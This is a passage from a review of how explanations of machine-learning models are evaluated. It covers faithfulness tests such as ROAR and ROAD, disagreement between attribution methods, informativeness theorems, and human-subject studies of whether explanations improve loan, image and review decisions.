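Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another fault, a form of encoding. They trained a network only on the pattern of removed pixels, without the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this network reached almost 80% accuracy for one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. A network retrained for ROAR can therefore recognise the class from the shape of the holes, which makes a good explanation look bad.

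If x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the pattern of removed pixels, then

I(x′;C) = I(x′;C|M) + I(M;C) − I(M;C|x′).

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. ROAR is supposed to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. But if the holes are plainly visible, the last term is zero, and the left side also includes all the information in the pattern of holes.

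Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the diagonal ones 1/12. With this change, retraining the model hardly affected how eight attribution methods ranked (the rank correlation was 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal). ROAD therefore skips this step, which cut the time to test one attribution method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

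ROAD is also more consistent. With fixed replacement values, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of the methods, with a correlation of 0.01 without retraining. With ROAD, the correlation was 0.58. Consistent rankings can still be wrong, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR and ROAD both favour blurry maps.

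That bias may have affected one of the few experiments to compare Shapley scores with an information bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues used ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy didn't fall until they had removed 70% of the pixels as ranked by DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. The bottleneck methods found important pixels much sooner. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, did slightly better still, but its advantage disappeared when they smoothed the maps from their own bottleneck method. Some of the differences between methods may therefore come from smoothness.

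Removal scores also need a comparison to be meaningful. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), one removal measure for a boosted-tree model was 0.62 whether the test removed the 3 highest-ranked features or 82. This could mean the top three features account for the whole effect, or that removing almost anything would have the same effect. Removing three random features would help distinguish these possibilities.

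### Raising the score without a better explanation

Hsia and colleagues showed that a model's owner can raise comprehensiveness without changing any prediction or explanation that a user sees. They gave a film-review classifier a detector that recognises whether the input is a whole review, only the words in an explanation, or a review without those words. Whole reviews still go to the original classifier. When a review lacks the explanation's words, the system sets its confidence in the predicted label to zero, as if those words had been essential.

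With the detector, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention, the weights that a language model gives to words as it processes them. For randomly chosen words, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65. The best score without the detector was 0.38, for LIME, so random explanations with the detector could beat every real method without it.

The detector creates a new model, and the higher scores correctly describe how that model responds to incomplete reviews. But users submit whole reviews, and on those the explanations are no better than before. The same study's results for EVAL-X showed that training an evaluator on incomplete inputs doesn't remove the problem either.

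### How often attribution methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) report the comparison of six attribution methods that Sarpong and Commey cite. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees mostly compared the top features, their order and their signs. Almost all thought the sizes of scores from different methods weren't comparable.

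Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires the features to be in the same positions. They applied the measures to tables, text and images:

- On records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.
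- On news texts, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- On photographs divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.
- On single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Some of these measures are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. For the defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, and two random sets of five would share 71% of their features on average. The news result is more striking because the texts averaged about 44 words. Two random sets of 11 words would overlap by only 25% on average, which left more room for agreement above chance.

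High agreement doesn't prove fidelity either. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide patches and fit a linear model to the results, so they could make the same errors. Disagreement doesn't always mean that one method is wrong. In the tests on tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. If a model outputs 2x and x is 0, the gradient is 2 and the gradient times the input is 0. Both are correct, because the gradient measures how fast the output changes with x, and the gradient times the input measures how much x contributes to the output.

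Practitioners had no reliable way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed them such explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test an explanation without removing features by generating data from a known rule, training a model on the data and counting how often the explanation picks out the features in the rule. The artificial datasets with 11 features that exposed encoding in L2X worked this way. But the model may not have learned the rule, in which case an explanation that correctly shows the model using a feature outside the rule counts as an error. Writing the model by hand, as in the four-row example, avoids this problem, but hand-written models may not behave like trained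 ones.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports a benchmark of this kind for tabular data, and no attribution method was best throughout. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), which also uses simulated data, warns that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under a different baseline. So even when the underlying rule is known, the correct attribution depends on the baseline chosen.

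Higgs, Jones and colleagues make this point with real physics. Higgs and colleagues used Lorenz-63, a system of three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 and that scientists often use to study chaos in the weather. They trained a neural network to forecast the system's three variables a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). From the equations they then calculated three reference answers, one for each type of attribution:

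- how fast each forecast changes with each variable, for plain gradients;
- that rate multiplied by the variable's value, for gradient times input and similar methods;
- the rate added up along a path from the average state, for Integrated Gradients and Shapley scores.

One test compared seven methods with the references at 500 points. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, except for one method that ignores negative contributions. With the other references, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. This supports the view that many disagreements arise because the methods compute different quantities. The choice of agreement measure also matters, because the signs of the scores agreed with mismatched references 65% to 76% of the time, which might make a mismatch look acceptable.

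The study tests fidelity less directly, because its references describe the physics and not the network. A gradient method calculates the network's own gradient, so if the result differs from the physical gradient, the network has learned the wrong gradient. Higgs and colleagues found that explanations matched the physics worst in the stable parts of the system, where the forecasts were best. Small errors don't grow much there, so a network can forecast well without learning the right relationships. An explanation that shows the relationships the network did learn is faithful to it, even though it scores badly against the reference.

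### Fidelity of cases

Explanations by cases need different tests. We can test a list of similar cases by running the model on each one and counting how many outputs match its output for the input being explained. The real outcomes should not affect the count, so the loan officer's list of five similar applicants passes with five out of five, although one of them kept up with the payments.

Agreement also needs a comparison with chance. If a lender approves 90% of applicants, then on average 90% of randomly chosen cases will have the same outcome as an approved applicant. Even agreement far above chance may show only that similar people get similar outputs, not that the model relied on the features that make them similar.

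The most direct way to check whether a training example influenced a prediction is to remove the example and retrain the model, as Koh and Liang do, but random differences between training runs can hide a small effect. For a counterfactual, one query shows whether the output changes, but showing that no closer counterfactual exists is much harder.

These differences make the three families hard to compare. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) notes that each type of explanation has its own measures, and that too few datasets come with reliable expected explanations. Few recent benchmarks seem to test more than one family. *AGOP-IxG* covers only attributions, and Shanklin and colleagues' analysis covers attributions and selected features but not counterfactuals. A single score for all three families would be hard to interpret anyway,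 since Shapley scores divide credit among features, while a counterfactual gives a change that would alter the prediction.

### Predicting other outputs

A more general test is whether an explanation helps to predict the model's output on other inputs. For feature scores, one such measure is infidelity, the third of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues compare. It is the average of

(Σ φᵢ dᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − d)])²,

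where φᵢ is the score of feature i and d is a random change to the input. A low value means that the scores predict the changes in output well.

In the four-row example, the test starts at (1,1) and sets x1, x2 or both to 0, with equal probability. The output falls by −1/2 (a rise), 0 and 3/2 respectively. The Shapley scores, 0 and 1/4, predict falls of 0, 1/4 and 1/4, so the infidelity is 0.63. The best possible scores, 1/6 and 2/3, still have an infidelity of 0.44, because a sum of two scores can't reproduce the interaction between the features.

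Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask for much less. They want to know whether we can learn from an explanation anything certain about the model's other outputs that we couldn't learn from the prediction alone. Let ℱ be the set of models a person considers possible. The prediction at x₀ rules out every model with a different output there, which leaves ℱ_predict. The explanation then rules out every model that would have a different explanation, which leaves ℱ_explain.

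Now draw a random sample S of n inputs and list the combinations of outputs that the models in each set could give on S. The explanation is informative for samples of that size if

Pr(ℱ_explain|S ⊊ ℱ_predict|S) > 0.

Here |S means we look only at the outputs on S, and ⊊ means the first set of combinations is strictly smaller. There must therefore be some chance that the explanation rules out a combination that the prediction allowed. If no sample size makes this possible, the explanation is uninformative.

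An explanation must do more than rule out some models. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so among decision trees, seeing a zero gradient at x₀ rules out only those with a split exactly there. Moving that split very slightly gives a tree that fits the zero gradient and has the same outputs on the sample.

Suppose someone knows only that the four-row example has two yes/no features and four equally likely rows. Learning the prediction at (1,1) leaves the other three outputs unknown. Learning the Shapley scores as well leaves only one unknown. If the output at (1,0) is c, the output at (0,1) must be c + 1/2 and the output at (0,0) must be 3/2 − 2c. But we still can't tell whether changing x2 alone would change the prediction. If c is 1, it would have no effect, and if c is 0, it would lower the output from 1 to 0. The sufficient set {x1} implies that c is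 1, so the two explanations together determine the whole table.

### When explanations are informative

Günther and colleagues prove that this breaks down when the model could be arbitrarily complicated. Their theorems cover exactly calculated explanations of models for tabular data:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | A function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
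| SHAP, with the marginal average | A tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each feature | A tree up to a known depth |
| Anchor with a precision strictly between 0 and 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree up to a known depth |
| Anchor with a precision of 100% | | A tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | A tree up to a known depth, or a function with a known limit on its slope if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
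| Nearest counterfactual | | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function |

The proof for SHAP relies on the scores at x₀ depending only on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. If every feature is continuous, a random input will almost never share an exact value with x₀. A deep enough tree can therefore put a tiny leaf around each input in the sample and give it any output within the allowed range without changing the scores at x₀, so the scores don't restrict the outputs on the sample. A tree of limited depth has too few leaves to do this for a large enough sample.

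An ordinary counterfactual shows the output at a single point, and a complicated model can give any output a short distance away. The nearest counterfactual also guarantees that every input closer to the original one gets the original output, and a perfect anchor guarantees the output over a whole region. The negative results for the methods that fail hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that the anchors don't overlap.

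Related features can make SHAP uninformative even for simple models. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal and models that are constant on each square of a grid and whose average output is known to be zero. Changing such a model's output on combinations that never occur can produce whatever marginal scores are needed. The copied-feature example had the same weakness.

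### How far the theorems reach

Several assumptions limit how far the theorems apply to real explanations. The argument about SHAP requires continuous features. Credit data include many counts and categories, such as the number of late payments, and many applicants share the same values. The argument doesn't apply directly to such data, and in the four-row example the scores were informative.

The definition also covers only what someone can conclude with certainty. A person may reasonably believe that a trained model is unlikely to reverse its decision over a difference of one cent, even though a deep enough tree could. An explanation could then be evidence that the model behaves a certain way without proving it. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning for future work.

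An explanation can be useful even if it is uninformative in their sense. Suppose a refused applicant learns that the model would approve the same application with card balances of €2,000. This doesn't guarantee approval with balances of €1,990, and a random sample will almost never contain that exact application. But an applicant who can reproduce it will be approved, as long as the lender keeps the same model. The advice becomes unreliable if the applicant's income or age changes in the meantime.

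However, an explanation can meet the definition and still tell people very little, because it needs only some chance of ruling out one combination of outputs. For trees with a maximum depth of K, the proof uses a sample of about 2ᴷ inputs, which is about a million for a depth of 20. Günther and colleagues accept that being informative is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

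The theorems matter most to people who need a guarantee, such as an auditor or an applicant challenging a refusal. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' result, which is about attributions, they also cover anchors and counterfactuals. They suggest a practical remedy too: supplying a fact about the model along with the explanation, such as a limit on how fast the model's output can change. A lender could provide such a limit for some models, but calculating a useful one for a large neural network may be difficult.

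### Matching the measure to the explanation

The following table pairs each kind of explanation with the question it answers and a test that fits that question.

| Family | Question answered | Suitable measure | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: Shapley scores | How much does each feature contribute to the difference from a reference output? | Compare with exact scores for the same value function | A feature that guarantees the output can score zero |
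| Information: selected features | Which features are enough to predict the output? | Vary the other features and count how often the output stays the same; for learned selectors, also test for encoding | The choice of features can leak the answer |
| Information: scores in bits | How much information does the prediction need from each part of the input? | Remove the highest-scoring parts and query the original model | The scores don't show the direction or size of an effect |
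| Cases: similar examples | Which known cases does the model treat alike? | Compare the model's outputs on these cases with its outputs on random ones | The similarity may describe the data and not the model |
| Cases: influential examples | Which training examples affected the prediction? | Remove them and retrain | Estimates can be poor for neural networks and large groups |
| Cases: counterfactuals | What change would give a different output? | Query the model at the counterfactual and at inputs near it | A slightly different change may not work |
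| Cases: prototypes | Which learned examples does the model compare the input with? | Alter the rest of the image and check whether the similarity changes | The network and a person may find different things similar |

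## Usefulness: whether people understand or decide better

Explanations might help a loan officer predict what the model will output for the next applicant, make better lending decisions, or recognize when to overrule the model. The officer might also simply like them. Researchers have measured all four outcomes, and a gain on one often comes without a gain on the others.

### Predicting the model's output

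In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. This test is easy to design badly because many explanations reveal the answer. In the tests of L2X and VIBI, for example, people guessed a film review's label from the words chosen to explain that label. Someone who sees "wonderful" and "moving" will guess "positive" without learning anything about the model.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to close this loophole. They tested 32 undergraduates on models that labelled film reviews or predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In a second test, called counterfactual simulation, they saw a prediction with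 its explanation and predicted the model's output for a changed version of the input. The researchers balanced the cases the model got right and wrong so that students couldn't score well by always giving the true answer.

Hase and Bansal compared LIME, anchors, prototypes, step-by-step paths to a counterfactual, and a combination of all four. Only two gains were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and prototypes raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by nearly 10. The evidence is weak even for those two methods. The study included 20 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result among them. Some of the gain in forward simulation could also come from studying the examples twice, since no group studied them twice without explanations. The prototypes came with their own neural network, so students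 who saw them were predicting a different model. The other methods may have helped too, since the margins of error were 8 to 13 points.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether a more faithful explanation leads to better understanding. They showed 200 people curves made of 200 points. Each curve was a random walk with an extra peak (class A) or valley (class B), 30 points wide, added somewhere along it. The random walk had peaks and valleys of its own, so people needed help to find the added one. A heatmap marked the place but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley.

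The researchers generated the "AI's" answers from the rule rather than a real model, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation was. They varied correctness by shifting the highlighted region sideways, so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one. At 70%, for example, the shift was nine points out of 30. Each person saw only one level of correctness and worked through 20 practice curves, then 20 test curves without feedback.

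| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Average accuracy | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100% correctness. The comparison between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more between 70% and 55% correctness.

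They interpret this as a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors matter little. It may instead be a floor, since the average at 70% was already close to guessing and had little room left to fall. The average fell by 6.6 and 8.1 points in the two earlier steps, which looks more like a steady decline than a threshold. If so, small gains in fidelity could still matter for already fairly accurate methods, but this trial was too small to tell.

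Many people scored near chance even with a fully correct heatmap. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two found no pattern. Every group saw a heatmap, so the trial doesn't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

### How people read feature scores

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted a model's output from five features, with LIME or SHAP scores shown as bars. When the bars showed direction as well as size, all the students added up the bars for each class and chose the class with the larger total.

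When the bars showed only size, some students looked at the features with the longest bars and tried to remember similar cases. Others worked out each bar's direction from earlier examples and then added up the bars. A few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the features' values, and some gave up on the explanation.

Shapley scores sum to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline, a property called efficiency. People who see the scores as bars can add them to the baseline to get the prediction, but this teaches them nothing about what would happen if a feature changed. Accurately predicting the model's output with the bars visible is therefore poor evidence of understanding.

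A better test of whether people learn about the model is to take the bars away after training. Bin Rawshan and colleagues did this with 335 people online. Those who had trained with either kind of bar generally did better than those who had never seen any, so they did learn something. But the researchers had turned away another 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so typical users may learn less.

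### Judging whether the model is right

Most people who use a model care more about whether its output is correct than about predicting that output. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photographs with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, while others saw the three training photographs from the predicted class that were most similar as measured inside the network. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the rest contained small alterations designed to fool the classifier.

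| What people saw besides the label | Accuracy on everyday photographs | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and a Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and an Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and a heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

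People shown similar photographs did best on everyday subjects. The similar photographs all came from the predicted class, so if the classifier mistook one kind of bird for another, people could see that the birds looked different. This doesn't work when the wrong breed of dog looks almost the same as the right one. When results on unaltered dog photographs were weighted by how often each kind of case occurs in practice, people shown similar photographs still did best, at 82.9%, slightly ahead of the classifier alone. The harm came from the altered dog photographs, where explanations tended to make people accept wrong labels.

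Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on everyday photographs. Accuracy was 76.7% for the six who saw similar photographs and 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

They then checked whether automatic scores, which measured how well a heatmap matched a box drawn around the object, predicted people's accuracy when using the heatmap. The correlation was never above 0.22, so such scores, already weak evidence of fidelity, are also a poor guide to usefulness.

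### Placebo explanations

The heatmap made without the classifier highlighted the most noticeable object in the photograph, regardless of what the classifier had used. People did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people explanations from two models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. They asked which model would be more accurate on New York listings. The explanations were SHAP scores, the weights of two kinds of linear model (ridge and lasso), or, as a placebo, random numbers.

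| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP scores | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 27 features, people who saw SHAP scores chose correctly 19.5 percentage points more often than by guessing. People who saw random numbers as a placebo beat guessing by 10.2 points, so SHAP's advantage over the placebo was 9.3 points, about half its advantage over guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with no useful explanation chose the model with the smaller error on the example shown, despite being told not to rely on it. That model was the right choice in six cases out of ten.

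Highlighting random words also helped people spot fake hotel reviews in an experiment by Lai and Tan. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the results and found that highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Showing two similar reviews raised it by 8 points (4 to 11), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10).

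Random highlights carry no information about the review or the model's reasons, so their benefit must have another cause. They might make people read more carefully. They might also make the prediction look better supported, so people follow it more often, which raises accuracy if the model spots fake reviews better than people do. The reanalysis doesn't separate these causes. Without the placebo, a reader would probably credit all 10 points to the choice of highlighted words, though the evidence that this choice helps is a 3-point difference between overlapping intervals.

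Guo and colleagues also say why an explanation can improve a decision. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to do a biopsy, which is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it is worth 0.5 either way. If 40% of patients have the disease and the doctor knows nothing else, a biopsy is worth 0.4 on average, so it is best to skip it for everyone and get 0.5. Now suppose a scan divides the patients into two equal groups with risks of 70% and 10%. Doing a biopsy only in the first group is worth ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.6 on average, so the scan adds 0.1.

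An explanation computed from the scan and the model's prediction can't raise this above 0.6 for an ideal doctor, who already knows what every scan implies, but it can help a real doctor who would otherwise miss something in the scan. The possible gain therefore depends on how much of the available information people fail to use without help. In the hotel study, people's unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the value available in the reviews.

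The same analysis helps to explain why four kinds of highlighting changed accuracy by only −2 to +1 points in a study where people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained little that people hadn't already used in their own judgements. Guo and colleagues sensibly suggest testing people without explanations first, to see whether an explanation could add anything. They also cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions made with AI help.

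### Explanation styles in loan decisions

Predictive process monitoring forecasts how a business process, such as a loan application, will end. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 179 people four loan applications with a model's predictions, two of which were wrong. People decided once before seeing an explanation (LIME scores, anchors or counterfactuals) and again afterwards. Half heard that the model was 96% accurate and half that it was 63% accurate, although the model was the same.

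Only counterfactuals produced a significant improvement, raising the average number of correct decisions across both groups from 2.07 to 2.38 out of four. Most of the gain came from people who thought the model was 63% accurate, perhaps because they examined the explanations more critically.

This doesn't show that counterfactuals are better than the alternatives. LIME's average gain was 0.20 decisions, not far below the 0.31 for counterfactuals, and Chae and colleagues didn't test the difference between them. No group decided twice without an explanation, so part of each gain may come from seeing the application a second time.

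### Relying on the model only when it is right

Suppose a model is right about 70 of 100 loan applicants. Without an explanation, a loan officer follows it in 60 of those 70 cases and in 15 of the 30 where it is wrong. The officer rejects the other 15 wrong predictions, and so makes 60 + 15 = 75 correct decisions. With an explanation, the officer follows the model in 64 of the 70 cases and 19 of the 30. The officer now follows it in 83 cases instead of 75, but still makes 64 + 11 = 75 correct decisions.

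*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a trial in which 320 people predicted someone's income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and most also saw its written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but their accuracy didn't measurably change. Much of the extra reliance seemed to occur when the prediction was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

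These written explanations don't belong to any of the three families, but they are a warning because language models can write up Shapley scores or counterfactuals just as fluently. The most persuasive style didn't improve accuracy either, and it made people slower.

Past cases may help people rely on a model more selectively. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Chen and others that compared similar examples with feature scores on two tasks, predicting income and identifying occupations from biographies. Only the examples improved overall accuracy. This agrees with the result for everyday photographs, though the result for dog breeds shows that the benefit depends on whether people can interpret the examples.

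### Liking an explanation

People's ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for measuring performance. Hase and Bansal found no sign that ratings predicted how much an explanation helped in counterfactual simulation. Students rated the combination of four methods among the best, yet it didn't clearly improve their predictions. In the loan study by Chae and colleagues, people were most satisfied with anchors, which produced almost no gain, and least satisfied with counterfactuals.

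People don't always prefer explanations that help them. In the Bayesian Case Model experiment, prototypes helped people choose the right group of recipes, but people didn't rate the prototypes significantly higher than lists of ingredients.

People can also believe they understand a model when they don't. In the trial by Baer and colleagues, 40% of participants with 70% correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although they predicted it little better than chance. Among those with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. Ratings in that group correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43), but in the other groups there was mostly almost no correlation. Users therefore can't rely on a feeling of understanding to tell whether an explanation is correct. The preference for semi-factuals with a reason has the same limitation, because nobody tested whether the reason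 improved decisions.

### Professionals

Most participants in these trials were students or online workers. Professionals know more about the task, so they could be better at spotting a bad explanation or have less to learn from a good one.

Kenny and colleagues describe a trial by Bhattacharya and others in which 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a medical prediction model by editing its training data. One group saw statistics about the data, another saw SHAP-based feature importance and decision rules, and a third saw both. The third group improved the model's accuracy significantly more than the other two, and the group with only SHAP and rules came last. But the differences were small, and the trial measured the quality of the retrained model, not decisions about patients.

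Guo and colleagues used hospital records to estimate how much explanations could help doctors decide on further tests after a chest X-ray. Similar cases alone carried more information than LIME or SHAP scores alone, but none of the explanations added much to the radiologists' reports. No doctor saw the explanations, so the study measures only their potential. The results suggest that a method that helps beginners may do little for specialists.

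### Challenging a decision

A person subject to a decision has different needs. In its ruling of 27 February 2025 on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated an explanation as a way for the customer to understand and challenge an automated decision. It suggested that a counterfactual might be appropriate.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that such an explanation gives weak grounds for challenging a decision. They distinguish a challenge from recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was correct and asks what to change, while one who challenges it believes they would have repaid and needs evidence that the lender made a mistake.

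Suppose a model refuses someone a loan, and LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chance of approval. This seems backwards, so the model is probably wrong somewhere near this applicant, but the refusal itself could still be right. Similarly, if a counterfactual shows that the model would approve an almost identical applicant, the mistake could be the approval.

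Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- Other models with equally good support disagree about the applicant. The home-equity models that Chen and colleagues compared had nearly the same accuracy, for example, but could still disagree about individuals.
- The lender used incorrect information, and correcting it would change the decision.
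- The lender overlooked other evidence that would outweigh the features it used.

An explanation can help with the second kind by showing the applicant which records to check, but feature scores can point to the wrong ones. In the four-row example, if the lender recorded x1 as 1 when it was really 0, the model outputs 1 instead of the correct 3/2. But x1 has a Shapley score of zero, so an applicant who checked only high-scoring features would miss the error. The sufficient set {x1} would lead the applicant to the error.

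The Court's requirement that companies disclose which personal data they used therefore matters at least as much for challenging a decision as its suggestion about counterfactuals. Applicants can check the disclosed data for errors, although they can't learn from it whether another model would have approved them. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law already gives people some rights to all three kinds of evidence.

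Evidence is also of little use if nobody has to consider it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that a meaningful challenge depends on legal safeguards as well as explanations. If an employee makes the final decision, the applicant also needs to know how the employee used the model's recommendation.

### AI models as stand-ins for participants

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Kenny and colleagues tested whether AI models could replace the participants. They adapted five earlier studies and gave them to 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. For four of the studies, they ranked the explanations by performance or rating, and compared the models' rankings with those from the original participants. In the fifth, people imagined being refused a loan and were generally less willing to follow advice that required larger changes.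 The original materials were unavailable, so Kenny and colleagues generated new advice and measured how consistently the models preferred smaller changes.

| Study | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Persuading people to watch a film | 0.76 |
| Teaching people to predict blood alcohol | 0.71 |
| Relying on income predictions | 0.67 |
| Improving a medical model | 0.57 |
| Preferring smaller changes after a refused loan (not compared with people's own ranking) | 0.51 |

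The average over all five was 0.65. Individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Three of the studies compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three conditions without ties has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. The human rankings are also uncertain. In the blood-alcohol study, people were 63.6% accurate with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither, so another group of people might well have produced a different order. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human ranking exactly on two studies but had a correlation of −0.5 on the study with healthcare professionals.

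Explanations help people largely because people overlook things, but AI models may not overlook the same things. When Kenny and colleagues had models identify occupations from biographies, the models did so well without help that explanations could improve little. The researchers left this task out of their main results.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built limited memory into their simulated participants. They fitted the simulations to real people's answers and used them to suggest hypotheses for later trials.

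Kenny and colleagues likewise recommend AI models as a supplement to trials with people, for example to choose which explanations to test. They expect the rankings to be most reliable when the explanations are very different. A developer who wants to know whether a small change to SHAP makes it more useful would still need to test it with people.
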